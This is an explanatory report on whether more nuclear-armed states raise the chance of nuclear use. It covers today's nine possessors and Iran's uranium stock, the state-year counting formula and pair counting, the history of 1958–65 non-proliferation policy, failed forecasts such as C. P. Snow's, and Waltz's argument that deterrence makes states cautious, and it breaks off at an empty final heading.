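# Nuclear proliferation as a model of how the number of capable actors affects the chance of catastrophic use

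## Who has nuclear weapons, and what counts as using them

Nuclear proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons to states that did not have them before. One state had such weapons in 1945, and nine have them now. Since about 1960, analysts have argued over how each new nuclear state changes the chance that somebody uses a weapon. Pessimists reason that every new government with a bomb is one more that might fire it or lose control of it. Optimists answer that nuclear weapons make governments careful, so a new arsenal may even lower the danger. Writers on terrorism, biotechnology and artificial intelligence have since borrowed the pessimists' reasoning. How well that reasoning works depends on what counts as an actor and what counts as a use, and neither is clear-cut in the nuclear case.

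### The possessors

A possessor is a state that holds usable nuclear weapons. Kristensen and Korda (2026) count nine in *World nuclear forces*, published in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's 2026 yearbook, and estimate that they held 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of those were in military stockpiles for potential use, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. The same nine states appear in Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026), a 1 December broadcast about a United Nations conference that none of them attended.

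| State | Date | What the date rests on |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | First test in July, attacks on Japan in August |
| Soviet Union, now Russia | 1949 | First test |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | First test |
| France | 1960 | First test |
| China | 1964 | First test |
| Israel | about 1967 | Historians' estimate; no acknowledged test |
| India | 1974 or 1998 | One "peaceful" explosion, then weapons tests |
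| Pakistan | 1998 | First tests; probably able to assemble a weapon some years before |
| North Korea | 2006 | First test |

Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, but historians usually place its first usable devices just before the Six-Day War of June 1967. It is harder to say when India first had usable weapons. Its government described the 1974 explosion as peaceful, and its forces had no weapon they could deliver at the time. India tested weapons openly in May 1998, but it had probably had usable ones for several years by then.

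These disputes make little difference to the many estimates of nuclear risk that measure exposure in state-years. A state-year is one state possessing nuclear weapons for one year. The dates in the table, with about a decade added for South Africa, give a little over 500 state-years by the end of 2026. Moving India's date from 1998 to 1974 adds 24, or about five per cent.

South Africa is the only state to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. It made six in the late 1970s and the 1980s, dismantled them around 1990, and disclosed this publicly in 1993. Lists of former nuclear states often include Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, but their case is weaker. They had Soviet weapons on their territory when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and had sent them all to Russia by the end of 1996, but Moscow had kept control of the means to launch them. It is therefore doubtful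 that Ukraine had usable weapons in 1992. If control is the test, countries such as Germany and Italy do not count either, because only an American president can release the American bombs they host.

### Iran after the war

Neither list of nine includes Iran, which has been at war with the United States and Israel since 28 February 2026, in part over whether it would ever acquire nuclear weapons. Iran has no known nuclear weapon, but it had a large stock of enriched uranium when inspectors last checked. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects civilian nuclear sites, puts the stock at 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60 per cent, according to Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026). Enrichment raises the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Weapons grade is about 90 per cent, and uranium at 60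 per cent needs little further enrichment to reach it.

Nobody outside Iran can say where that uranium is. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed* (Murphy, 2026) reported in November that American and Israeli strikes in June 2025 had destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants then known to be operating. Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed sites, and in the latest quarter they visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, told the UN Security Council in October that his agency had seen no sign of repair or rebuilding at the damaged facilities. That is reassuring about those plants, but Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025. Inspectors had planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing began. The agency still does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains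 nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

Iran maintains that its programme is peaceful. Ynet's *Iran’s Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* (2026) reports that American intelligence assesses that Khamenei, who became leader after the war's opening strikes killed his father, wants a nuclear warhead that would fit on a long-range missile. The assessment concerns his intentions rather than what Iran has. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) described peace talks as stalled on 7 December, with the two sides still exchanging strikes. On the public evidence, Iran is still not on the list of nuclear-armed states, but the regular inspections that would normally check this lapsed a year and a half ago.

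### Those who could, and those who did

A capable actor is anyone able to cause the catastrophe in question, or to acquire the means, whether or not they have done so. Iran, for example, is a capable actor but does not possess nuclear weapons. Actors capable of acquiring nuclear weapons have long far outnumbered those that possess them, and many early forecasts were wrong because forecasters confused the two groups.

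Around 1960 analysts spoke of the "Nth country", meaning whichever state would get the bomb next. That year William Davidon, Marvin Kalkstein and Christoph Hohenemser published *The Nth Country Problem and Arms Control* for the National Planning Association, an American policy group. They judged about a dozen countries technically ready to start a successful weapons programme, among them Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, Sweden, Switzerland and West Germany. John F. Kennedy, campaigning for president that October, warned that ten, fifteen or twenty nations might have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964. At a press conference in March 1963 he feared ten nuclear powers by 1970, and a president in the 1970s who would face a world with fifteen to twenty-five. (The novelist and scientist C. P. Snow also predicted in 1960 that some of the bombs would go off, which is a separate claim.)

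Five states had nuclear weapons at the end of 1964. In 1975 there were six, or seven if India's explosion counts. Kennedy's lowest figure for the 1970s was more than twice the actual number. Half a century later there are still fewer than ten, and no state has joined the list since North Korea in 2006.

Kennedy was arguing for a treaty to ban nuclear tests, and his forecast described a world in which such efforts failed, so it would be unfair to call it simply a mistake. Those efforts partly succeeded. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the five that had tested before 1967, and every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons. Many of the countries that analysts worried about in 1960 also had an American promise of protection, and NATO members and Japan rely on one today. The forecasts may have been too high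 because policy worked or because fewer governments wanted the bomb than outsiders supposed, and the forecasts alone cannot settle which. They were reasonably good at identifying which countries could build a bomb, but worse at predicting which would. Some of the countries they listed never built one, while Pakistan and North Korea, which did, were not among those considered most likely to in 1960.

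From 1964 to 1967, the American weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, ran the Nth Country Experiment to test whether a few well-trained people without access to secret information could produce a credible design for a nuclear explosive with modest effort. The laboratory gave the task to young physicists who had recently finished their doctorates and had never worked on weapons, and it concluded that they could do it.

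The Livermore experiment covered only design. A state also needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are the hardest and most expensive parts of a weapons programme, and since the 1970s efforts to stop the spread of the bomb have concentrated on controlling these materials and the equipment that makes them. The experiment showed that secrecy about design was a weak barrier, but not that any country with a physics department was about to become a nuclear power. It also meant that the number of capable actors would grow with industry and education, whatever happened to the number of possessors. Anyone relating the number of actors to the chance of catastrophe will get very different inputs from these two counts, since the number of possessors has hardly changed in twenty years.

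### Five ways a weapon can go off

The United States is the only country to have used nuclear weapons in war, against Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Future use could come about in very different ways.

In *deliberate first use*, a government orders a nuclear attack knowing that it has not suffered one. In *use on a false alarm*, a government means to retaliate but strikes first, because it wrongly believes that a nuclear attack on its own country has begun. *Unauthorised use* happens when people with physical control of a weapon fire it against their government's wishes. An *accidental explosion* is one that nobody intends, as when a bomber crashes and the nuclear weapon on board detonates. *Terrorist use* is an attack by a non-state group with a nuclear weapon that it has stolen, bought or built.

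Definitions of nuclear war differ in which items on this list they include. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) defines it as "an event in which one state attacks another state with nuclear weapons". This covers deliberate first use and use on a false alarm, which are the two main branches of the paper's 14-scenario model. It excludes terrorism, unauthorised detonations and accidents, but if one of these sets off a nuclear war between states, that war counts. For example, a terrorist nuclear bomb in a capital city would not count on its own, but a nuclear war would count if it began because the victim's government mistook the bomb for a foreign attack and fired nuclear weapons at the supposed culprit.

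The definition also covers uses of any size. One small weapon used against a warship counts as nuclear war, and so does an exchange of thousands. A count of nuclear wars therefore doesn't show this difference in scale, which matters greatly to anyone worried mainly about catastrophe.

An episode from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 shows that whether an event counts as nuclear war can depend on the definition. American forces dropped depth charges on a Soviet submarine to make it surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the commander, Valentin Savitsky, ordered his crew to ready the torpedo, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow the launch. In other accounts, Arkhipov only helped to calm him, and the submarine never came close to firing. If the torpedo had sunk an American ship against Moscow's intentions, and both governments had then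 drawn back, the event would not have been a nuclear war under Baum and colleagues' definition.

*First use* means the first nuclear attack in a conflict, whether deliberate, mistaken or unauthorised. Most people would say that an unauthorised attack was still a use of nuclear weapons. Including such attacks is also more useful for studying how the number of nuclear states affects risk, because every new arsenal brings new officers as well as a new government. This report treats terrorism and accidental explosions without an attack separately.

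### Chances, rates and independence

A *probability* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how likely an event is. The probability of nuclear war has a definite meaning only for a stated period, such as the probability of at least one nuclear war in the next ten years. An *annual probability* covers one year. Two probabilities matter most here. *Per-possessor risk*, written p, is the chance that a given possessor starts nuclear use in a given year. *Total risk* is the chance that at least one possessor does so in a stated period.

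A *rate* is the number of events per unit of time, and people often mistake it for a probability. If nuclear wars came at random at a steady rate of one every ten years, the expected number in a decade would be one. The probability of at least one would be about 63 per cent, because some decades would have two or three wars and others none. At low rates the difference hardly matters, and a rate of 0.01 a year is almost the same as an annual probability of 1 per cent.

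*Conditional probability* is the chance of one event given that another has happened. Baum and colleagues illustrate it with baseball. The Cleveland Indians had won the World Series twice in 114 years, or about 1.8 per cent a year, but bookmakers gave the strong 2018 team a 17 per cent chance. The long-run average was correct but a poor guide to that season, just as p for the United States, averaged over eighty years, is a poor guide to the risk in the last week of October 1962.

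The same paper gives a simple model of why p changes. Each state has some *inclination* to launch a nuclear attack, normally very low, and a *threshold* that this inclination must cross before the state launches one. War, crises and false alarms raise the inclination. The threshold depends on who is in charge, how strongly leaders feel the norm against nuclear use, and what weapons they have. Low-yield nuclear weapons may lower it, and good conventional alternatives may raise it. Outsiders can't observe the inclination or the threshold, which is partly why the three authors publish no estimate of the probability of nuclear war. They say any figure would involve a great deal of guesswork.

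*Independence* means that learning about one event does not change the probability of another. Take two possessors, each with a p of 1 per cent. If they are independent, the chance that at least one starts nuclear use this year is 1 − 0.99 × 0.99, or 1.99 per cent, nearly double. If their risks are so tightly linked that in any year either both would start or neither would, the chance is 1 per cent, and the second possessor adds nothing to it. Real pairs of states fit neither case. A crisis between India and Pakistan raises the danger from both at once, which links their risks. Fear of one may also restrain the other, but that would change the restrained state's p rather than link the two risks.

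### Deterrence and the second strike

Strategists call this kind of restraint *deterrence*, which means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect unacceptable retaliation. It works only if the attacker can be identified, has something to lose and believes the threat.

Deterrence also requires weapons that can survive an attack. If a government thinks it can destroy all of its enemy's nuclear weapons in a first strike, the enemy's threat to retaliate won't deter it, and in a crisis both sides have a reason to strike first. A state has a *second-strike capability* if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still inflict unacceptable damage in return. Governments seek this capability by putting missiles on submarines, moving them around on trucks, burying them in hardened silos, or building more of them.

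A quicker and cheaper method is to keep the weapons on high alert, ready to launch before the enemy's weapons arrive. Analysts generally believe that high alert deters attacks. It also makes a mistaken launch more likely, because it leaves less time to check whether a warning is real. Baum and colleagues point out that the safest alert level depends on the relative size of these two risks. The choice is hardest for a government with a small new arsenal, because it has few weapons and few places to hide them.

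## The argument that more possessors make use certain

In December 1960 the novelist C. P. Snow, who had been a scientist and then a British official for twenty years, told American scientists in *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science* that they had a duty to speak up about what they knew. His main example was the bomb. He argued that if enough states made enough nuclear weapons, some would blow up, and that scientists knew this with "the certainty of statistical truth". He predicted that it would happen within ten years.

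Snow argued that a dozen or more states could equip themselves with nuclear bombs in about six years. China and several others would do so unless governments agreed to restrict nuclear arms, beginning with a ban on tests. Some of these bombs would then go off through "accident, or folly, or madness", and Snow thought the motives made no difference. He reasoned that the chances grow with the number of states and weapons, so an explosion would become certain and would happen by about 1970.

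The only statistical part of Snow's argument is that chances accumulate. The rest is a forecast about who would build bombs and a guess about how dangerous each new arsenal would be, and Snow put no figure on that danger.

The statistical step is the counting argument, the claim that total risk must climb towards certainty as possessors and years accumulate. The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz, its best-known opponent, gave one of the clearest statements of it. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Waltz (1981) summarised what most people believed and then attacked it. On the view he summarised, the chance that somebody fires a nuclear weapon in anger, or that an accidental explosion leads to a nuclear exchange, is finite though unknown, and it rises with the number of nuclear states. He gave the conclusion as "More is therefore worse." This version is much easier to defend than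 Snow's because it sets no date.

### The formula

Suppose there are N possessors, all with the same per-possessor risk p. The chance that one of them gets through a year without starting nuclear use is 1 − p. If the possessors and the years are all independent, the chance that every possessor gets through all of T years is 1 − p multiplied by itself N × T times. Total risk is whatever remains:

total risk = 1 − (1 − p)^(N×T)

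The exponent N × T is the number of state-years, so the formula gives the same risk for nine possessors over ten years as for three over thirty. The table shows the total risk over ten years for two possessors (the United States and the Soviet Union in the early 1950s), for today's nine, and for twenty, about as many as politicians feared in the 1960s.

| Per-possessor risk (p) | 2 possessors | 9 possessors | 20 possessors |
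|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 2% | 9% | 18% |
| 1% a year | 18% | 60% | 87% |

At the lower value of p (top row), total risk grows almost in proportion to the number of possessors, and going from two to twenty multiplies it by about nine. At the higher value (bottom row), the same increase multiplies the risk by less than five, because many of the extra uses fall in decades that would have seen a use anyway. Two possessors at 1 per cent are as dangerous as twenty at 0.1 per cent, so the value of p matters as much as the number of possessors.

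The formula implies that, for any fixed p above zero, total risk approaches 100 per cent as state-years accumulate. Snow was right to call that a statistical truth, but how long it takes depends on p. With twelve possessors, total risk reaches 95 per cent after about 2,500 years if p is 0.01 per cent, after 250 years if p is 0.1 per cent, and after 25 years if p is 1 per cent. For total risk to reach 95 per cent in ten years, p has to be about 2.5 per cent, which means that each possessor would start nuclear use once every forty years on average.

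On Snow's own timetable, p has to be even higher. There were four possessors when he spoke, and he expected the newcomers to have their bombs by the sixth year. Four possessors for six years and twelve for the next four make 72 state-years rather than 120, so 95 per cent certainty requires a p of about 4 per cent. Snow was counting any explosion, including an accident without an attack, so his p covers more than first use, which makes a high value a little easier to believe. Still, he did not get that value from physics or statistics. He may have had good reasons for thinking the danger was that high, but he did not give them in the address.

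Even the undated claim requires that the risk not fall too quickly. Suppose the chance of nuclear use anywhere in the world is 1 per cent this year and falls by a twentieth of its value each year after that. It never reaches zero, yet the total risk over all future time is only about 18 per cent. Eventual use is certain if the annual chance p stays constant or falls slowly enough, but not merely because p stays above zero.

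### What the formula takes for granted

Four assumptions do the work:

- Every possessor carries the same risk.
- Possessors act independently.
- The risk is the same every year, whatever happened before.
- A new possessor leaves the risk from the existing ones unchanged.

Assuming that all possessors pose equal risk has little effect on an estimate of the total risk, because when the risks are low the total depends almost entirely on their average. The assumption is much less reliable for predicting how much risk the next possessor will add, since the average of nine existing states may be a poor guide to the tenth. Most pessimists thought newcomers would be riskier than average. Time's essay *Nuclear Proliferation*, from about 1965, warned that the likelihood of use could rise even faster than the number of possessors. Smaller nations knew little about the costly systems that the major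 powers had built to prevent inadvertent or unauthorised use, and the American arms control official William Foster worried that some would have relatively little to lose.

That argument is about the character of new possessors and is separate from the argument about how many possessors there are. More possessors could mean more risk even if all of them were as careful as Britain, and one reckless newcomer could be very dangerous even if there were only three possessors. People who warned about proliferation usually made both arguments together, and Waltz was unusual in separating them.

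Possessors' risks of use are not independent when they share a crisis, as India and Pakistan have. Assuming a constant risk also ignores that states can learn to manage their weapons more safely, or forget how. Mueller (2010), in *Atomic Obsession*, which argues that people have greatly exaggerated the nuclear danger, accepts that more weapons would mean more accidents if nothing else changed, but points out that safety devices and procedures improved as the arsenals grew.

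Optimists reject the assumption that a new possessor leaves the risk from other states unchanged, because they think new arsenals make everybody more careful. Many pessimists rejected that assumption too. Time described catalytic war, in which a smaller power launches a nuclear strike to force a bigger one to come to its defence, as the most serious threat of all. In that case the newcomer adds its own risk and also raises the risk from states that already had the bomb. Theorists of the period disagreed even about whether new possessors raised or lowered the risk. *Nuclear Technology, Multipolarity, and International Stability* contrasts arms-control theory, which generally treated each additional independent nuclear power as a threat to stability, with an older tradition in which a world of several great powers was more stable than a world of two.

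### Counting pairs

A war needs at least two sides, so it may make more sense to count pairs of possessors than individual possessors. N possessors form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so two make one pair, five make ten and twenty make 190. Today's nine possessors make 36 pairs. A tenth would add nine more, increasing the number of pairs by 25 per cent and the number of possessors by 11 per cent.

Donald O'Shei, an American army colonel, recorded a version of this argument in *Implications of Nuclear Proliferation*, a case study for a State Department seminar in 1975–76. He described "the problem of simple probability", in which the more nations have nuclear weapons, the greater the odds that some of them will end up in a serious conflict, so the risk of first use "increases geometrically" with the number of possible scenarios. He added a comparison that was evidently going around at the time, in which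 two nuclear states are like chess, four like bridge, five like poker, and a larger number like Russian roulette.

"Geometrically" is too strong if it has its mathematical meaning, which is that each step multiplies the quantity by the same factor, as in 2, 4, 8, 16. The count of possessors does not grow like that, and neither does the count of pairs, which goes 36, 45, 55, 66 from nine possessors to twelve. Something close to geometric growth does appear if every possible grouping of two or more possessors is a separate scenario. Nine possessors allow 502 such groupings and ten allow 1,013, so each newcomer roughly doubles the number. But hardly any of those groupings correspond to a war that anybody might fight. O'Shei probably meant only that the risk grows faster than the number of states. (One quantity in the counting formula really is geometric. Each added possessor multiplies the chance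 of a year without nuclear use by 1 − p. If p is 1 per cent, that factor is 0.99.)

Even the 36 pairs are far too many, because most of them, such as Britain and France or Israel and India, are not hostile. A pair can reasonably be called hostile if at least one government treats the other as a likely opponent in war and plans its forces accordingly. There are about seven such pairs today, though someone else might add or remove one: the United States with Russia, China and North Korea; Russia with Britain and France; and India with Pakistan and China. Three of the seven belong to a single confrontation between Russia and NATO, so there are closer to five separate quarrels.

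The total risk depends heavily on how many pairs of states are counted. If each pair has a 0.1 per cent chance of nuclear war each year, the risk over ten years is 30 per cent for 36 pairs and 7 per cent for seven.

Bailo and Goldsmith, two political scientists who study whether nuclear weapons encourage smaller wars, found the same split in research on that question. Statistical studies tend to pool all pairs of states, while theoretical work and case studies cover almost exclusively the United States and the Soviet Union, or India and Pakistan. Pooling fills the data with pairs that have nothing to fight about. Studying only those two rivalries leaves out most of the others, including any that a new possessor would create.

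Counting hostile pairs also means that the effect of a tenth possessor depends on which state it is. A nuclear-armed Iran would add two hostile pairs, one with the United States and one with Israel, which currently has no nuclear-armed enemy. Brazil would add nine pairs, but probably no hostile ones. A simple count of possessors would rise by one in either case.

Counting only pairs of possessors also has a serious weakness, because it leaves out attacks on states without nuclear weapons. In August 1945, the only month in which a state has used nuclear weapons, there was one possessor and therefore no pair, so such a model would put the risk at zero. It also leaves out accidental explosions, which can happen without an enemy.

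Snow spoke of enough weapons as well as enough states, and warheads are a third possible unit to count. Counting them makes a new possessor look almost harmless, since a state that built ten bombs would add less than 0.1 per cent to the roughly 12,000 warheads that existed in January 2026. The number of warheads may be closer to the right measure for accidents in storage and transport, but it is the wrong measure for a deliberate attack, because the danger there comes from a new government with the power to order one, and that government needs only a few bombs.

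### The argument in policy

Politicians were using the counting argument before Snow gave it a statistical form. In September 1958, Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, told the United Nations General Assembly that keeping war in check would become harder "with every addition to the number of the nuclear Powers" (*Address by Mr. Frank Aiken to the United Nations General Assembly*). He wanted an agreement to restrict nuclear weapons to the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France, although France had not yet tested one.

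Four weeks later Aiken went further. In the speech printed in *Press Release containing a Speech by Minister of External Affairs Frank Aiken* (1958), he said that the danger seemed likely to grow "in geometric progression" with the number of possessors, not just in direct ratio to it. He reasoned that the existing possessors were great states with large cities and much to lose, and that their adversaries could retaliate, but that the weapons would in time reach states with much less to lose. He thought a new possessor might for a while be the only side with a bomb in a local quarrel, and would be strongly tempted to use it. Because great powers usually took sides in local wars, one old-fashioned bomb could set off a world war.

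Aiken therefore accepted deterrence between the great powers, and in September he had called a stable balance of terror between them the best hope for the present. But he argued that deterrence depended on conditions that later possessors would not meet. Each of his reasons contradicts one of the formula's assumptions, since he expected newcomers to have a higher p and their wars to spread to others. If he was right, simply counting possessors understates the danger.

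Aiken proposed a bargain in which states with nuclear weapons would not supply them to others, and states without them would not make them. It would at first last only as long as the negotiations over nuclear tests and any suspension that followed. He admitted that there was probably no sure way to detect a secret transfer. The UN General Assembly accepted the idea in stages. Its *Prevention of the wider dissemination of nuclear weapons* (1960) passed by 68 votes to none, with 26 abstentions, in the same month as Snow's address. The text Ireland's Department of External Affairs (1961) drafted for the following year's session warned that more possessors would "extend and intensify the arms race". The Assembly adopted Ireland's 1961 resolution by acclamation, which, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive, allowed the Irish to sidestep French objections. The archive also traces the bargain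 in the Non-Proliferation Treaty to Aiken's proposal of October 1958.

John F. Kennedy was a prominent advocate of this argument in the United States. As a senator, Kennedy (1959) warned in *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, Dave Epps Memorial Dinner* that many nations, with varied politics, would soon have nuclear weapons. On 26 July 1963, the day after negotiators in Moscow agreed on a treaty to ban nuclear tests everywhere except underground, he spoke as president in support of it. Kennedy (1963), in *Address to the Nation on the Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, gave four reasons for supporting the treaty, including that it could help to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. He asked Americans to imagine these weapons "in so many hands", in countries stable and unstable, responsible and irresponsible. He predicted that this would increase the chance of accidental war and force great powers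 to involve themselves in conflicts that would otherwise be local.

After China tested a nuclear bomb in October 1964, President Johnson asked a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defence secretary, what to do about further spread. The Committee on Nuclear Proliferation reported in January 1965. Its members had started with differing opinions, and they noted that the government was also divided over whether the spread could be stopped and at what cost. They concluded unanimously that new nuclear arsenals were an increasingly grave threat to the United States, however primitive the weapons and even if the states that held them were friendly.

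The point about friendly states comes close to pure counting, because it makes the number matter whoever the possessors are. The Committee on Nuclear Proliferation also argued more specifically that new arsenals would add "complexity and instability" to the balance between the United States and the Soviet Union, make neighbours more suspicious, and eventually threaten American lives directly. It expected one newcomer to lead to others. If India or Japan built a bomb, Pakistan, Israel and Egypt would probably follow, and it would then be unrealistic to hope that Germany would hold back. On this reasoning, the risk added by a tenth possessor includes the risk from the eleventh and twelfth that follow it. The counting formula leaves this out because it takes N as given.

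The committee recommended a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, a full test ban and nuclear-free zones in Latin America and Africa, and it named the Irish resolution of 1961 and the test ban of 1963 as steps to build on. The report's direct influence is less clear. Officials attached a draft presidential directive to carry out the recommendations, but Johnson never formally issued it. Arms Control Wonk's *The Gilpatric Committee Report* (2009) nominates the report as the most important American document on nuclear arms control to have received so little notice. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature three years after the report, followed the approach the report had recommended.

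None of these speeches and reports contains an estimate of p. Their purpose hardly required one, because a treaty with few drawbacks is worth having if each new possessor adds any risk. The size of p matters when prevention could itself do serious harm, as when a government considers bombing another country's nuclear plants or going to war over them. Showing that more possessors add risk is not enough to justify such measures.

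### The predictions that failed

Mueller has collected warnings that did not come true, including Snow's. The strategist Herman Kahn thought the world most unlikely to get through decades of unchecked arms racing. Before China's first test, the CIA director John McCone warned that nuclear war would become "almost inevitable". In 1974 the writer John McPhee quoted a scientist who expected a nuclear explosion to kill a lot of people "once every four or five years". In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international politics, declared that the world was moving towards a strategic nuclear war that nothing could prevent. Mueller (2018) repeated much of the list in the journal *Foreign Affairs* and concluded that either people had exaggerated the dangers or humanity had been extraordinarily lucky.

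Some forecasts on this list failed worse than others. The 1974 forecast was unconditional and gave a rate, so it is easy to check. One explosion every four or five years would have meant between ten and thirteen by the end of 2026. If that rate had been right, the chance of seeing none would have been less than one in 30,000. Morgenthau gave no date, so strictly speaking nothing has refuted him, but the Cold War rivalry he was writing about ended about ten years later without the war he thought unavoidable.

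Mueller explains later in the same book that McCone was warning of what would happen unless a much stronger Western alliance met the Chinese threat. Robert Johnson, a State Department official, made a better forecast. He looked at what China wanted its weapons for and judged it "exceedingly unlikely" that China would use them first unless it came under serious attack. Johnson was estimating p for one particular state, rather than adding one to the number of possessors.

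Snow's forecast was also conditional, and its condition is the best reply to Mueller. Snow said that governments could accept limits on nuclear arms, starting with a test ban, and run a finite risk. If they did not agree on tests, the Soviet-American arms race would speed up and other countries would join in. He called the explosions certain only in the second case. Mueller's article leaves the condition out. His book includes the part about the arms race but not the part about other countries, and thirty pages later it lists Snow's prediction of "China and several other states" as a separate failure. But Snow expected the explosions to follow from the spread of nuclear weapons, which largely did not happen. Governments signed a partial test ban in 1963, and by the end of 1970 only China and Israel had joined the four possessors of 1960.

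Snow's condition is a better defence of his date than of the level of danger he must have had in mind. From 1961 to 1970 the actual possessors accumulated about 50 state-years, instead of the 72 in his timetable. If p had been 4 per cent, the chance of getting through those ten years without an explosion would have been about one in eight. In 1970 he could therefore still have said that the world had taken the safer path and been lucky as well. But there were at least six possessors throughout the 1970s, so at that level of risk the chance of getting from 1961 to 1980 without an explosion would have been only about one in a hundred.

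## Whether a new possessor makes the others more cautious

In the counting formula, each possessor's risk stays the same however many other states have the bomb. The attacks of August 1945 give some reason to doubt that, because the United States was then the only possessor and nobody could retaliate in kind. Since 1949 there have been at least two possessors, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war. Waltz found it odd that so many people expected future nuclear states to do to one another what the existing ones never had.

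One episode is weak evidence, though. American leaders in 1945 were trying to end a world war, and there was not yet a custom against using the bomb. They then kept their monopoly for four years without using it again, even when the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948. A state that faces no nuclear retaliation therefore won't necessarily use the bomb, and the restraint since 1949 may have causes other than fear. Still, under the formula, one possessor is the safest number above zero, and the United States was the only possessor when it used the bomb in 1945.

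### Waltz's case for slow spread

Waltz argued that nuclear weapons raise the expected damage from war so much that states avoid any war that might lead to their use. A new arsenal should therefore make both its owner and its owner's enemies more careful. He also expected an effect on bystanders, because once two or more states have the bomb, a government that uses it even against a non-nuclear country cannot know how the other nuclear states will react.

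He thought American policy was wrong to resist all further spread of nuclear weapons, but he did not want governments to hand them out. He also thought rapid spread could be destabilising, because states need time to learn to live with the bomb. In 1981 he imagined an eventual world of ten, twelve or eighteen nuclear-armed states.

Waltz's case depends first on leaders caring about the losses they could suffer. They need not be highly rational, only averse to catastrophic risks. Waltz contrasted Britain and France, which blundered into the Crimean War in the 1850s expecting an easy victory, with Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. He also addressed the rulers people usually gave as counterexamples. Idi Amin of Uganda stopped goading Britain once it seemed British troops might come. Muammar Qaddafi of Libya traded air raids with Egypt in 1977 and then accepted mediation.

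Hitler is a harder case. Waltz thought the threat of nuclear retaliation would almost surely have deterred him in the 1930s, but admitted that it is easy to imagine Hitler firing nuclear weapons in 1945, whatever the consequences for Germany. Waltz gave two reasons to doubt that Hitler would have done so. First, a beaten ruler may lose his authority, as when Hitler apparently ordered gas warfare early in 1945 and nobody responded. Second, no country would push a nuclear-armed enemy to the point of total defeat. But that would require a country to judge correctly, in the middle of a war, when its enemy will become desperate, which is hard to do.

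A more basic objection is that fear of nuclear war can also make leaders bolder. The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a review of a book-length debate between Waltz and the political scientist Scott Sagan, points out that many wars have no clear attacker for a threat to deter. In 1939 Hitler and Britain each wanted the other to back down over Poland, and war came because neither did. A leader who believes his opponent is terrified of nuclear war has a reason to push harder. The strategist Thomas Schelling called such confrontations contests in risk-taking, which the side more willing to run the risk tends to win.

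The review's best evidence is that Soviet foreign policy quickly hardened after the 1949 test, and the winter of 1950–51 was among the darkest periods of the Cold War. On this account, the bomb made a new possessor more aggressive, at least at first. This is awkward for Waltz's claim that possession itself makes states cautious, even though no nuclear attack followed.

Waltz's second premise is that small nuclear forces can survive an attack. To destroy such a force, an attacker must know how many weapons there are and where, and must be sure that nobody will move or fire them first. In 1962 the American air force promised to destroy 90 per cent of the Soviet missiles in Cuba, but would not guarantee all of them. Waltz suggested that a small state could deploy ten real weapons and ten dummies and let its enemies guess which were real. He added that everybody seems to think terrorists could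 hide a bomb, so states should be able to as well.

That shows that a small force can survive, but not that new possessors will build one that can. Sagan doubted that military organisations would do so if left to themselves. Even a force that can survive may not make other states more cautious. *Waltzing to Armageddon?* argues that without a settlement the United States would probably have invaded Cuba at the end of October 1962, although American officials believed that some of the missiles would be ready to fire by then.

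The third premise is that deterrence requires very little. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary for most of the 1960s, wanted to be able to destroy a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and at least half of Soviet industry. Waltz called such requirements absurdly high. He asked whether Libya would attack Israel's nuclear weapons if two bombs might survive and fall on Tripoli and Benghazi. In his view, the belief that retaliation is possible is enough to deter an attacker. He also thought weak states could make believable threats more easily than strong ones, because they would be defending their own survival rather than an ally's.

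There are some apparent exceptions. Steward's *Assessing The Uncertainty Of Nuclear Deterrence* lists Egypt, Syria, Iraq and Argentina as states that attacked nuclear-armed countries or their territories. Waltz's theory can accommodate three of them. He held that a nuclear threat protects only what unambiguously belongs to the state making it, and in 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked land that Israel had occupied six years earlier. Argentina seized the Falklands, distant islands whose loss did not endanger Britain. But Iraq fired missiles at Tel Aviv and Haifa in 1991, and Iran has fired many more at Israel since 2024. Neither country was about to destroy Israel, which may be why both were willing to attack. If so, an enemy can do considerable harm to a nuclear-armed state before nuclear deterrence begins to work.

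Part of Waltz's case is also out of date. He credited the long peace to nuclear weapons and to a world with only two great powers, in which each knew exactly whom to watch. He expected the two-power world to outlast the spread of the bomb because no third state could compete with the Americans and the Soviets. Since then the Soviet Union has collapsed and China has become a major military power. Cimbala (2017), in *Nuclear Proliferation in the Twenty-First Century*, argues that a world of many regional nuclear rivalries may be much harder to manage than the Cold War was.

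Some of Waltz's optimism was about the severity of a nuclear war, not its likelihood. He thought that if weak states used their few weapons, the great powers would stay out and the world would not end. Someone could accept this and still expect first use to become more likely as more states acquire nuclear weapons.

### More small wars

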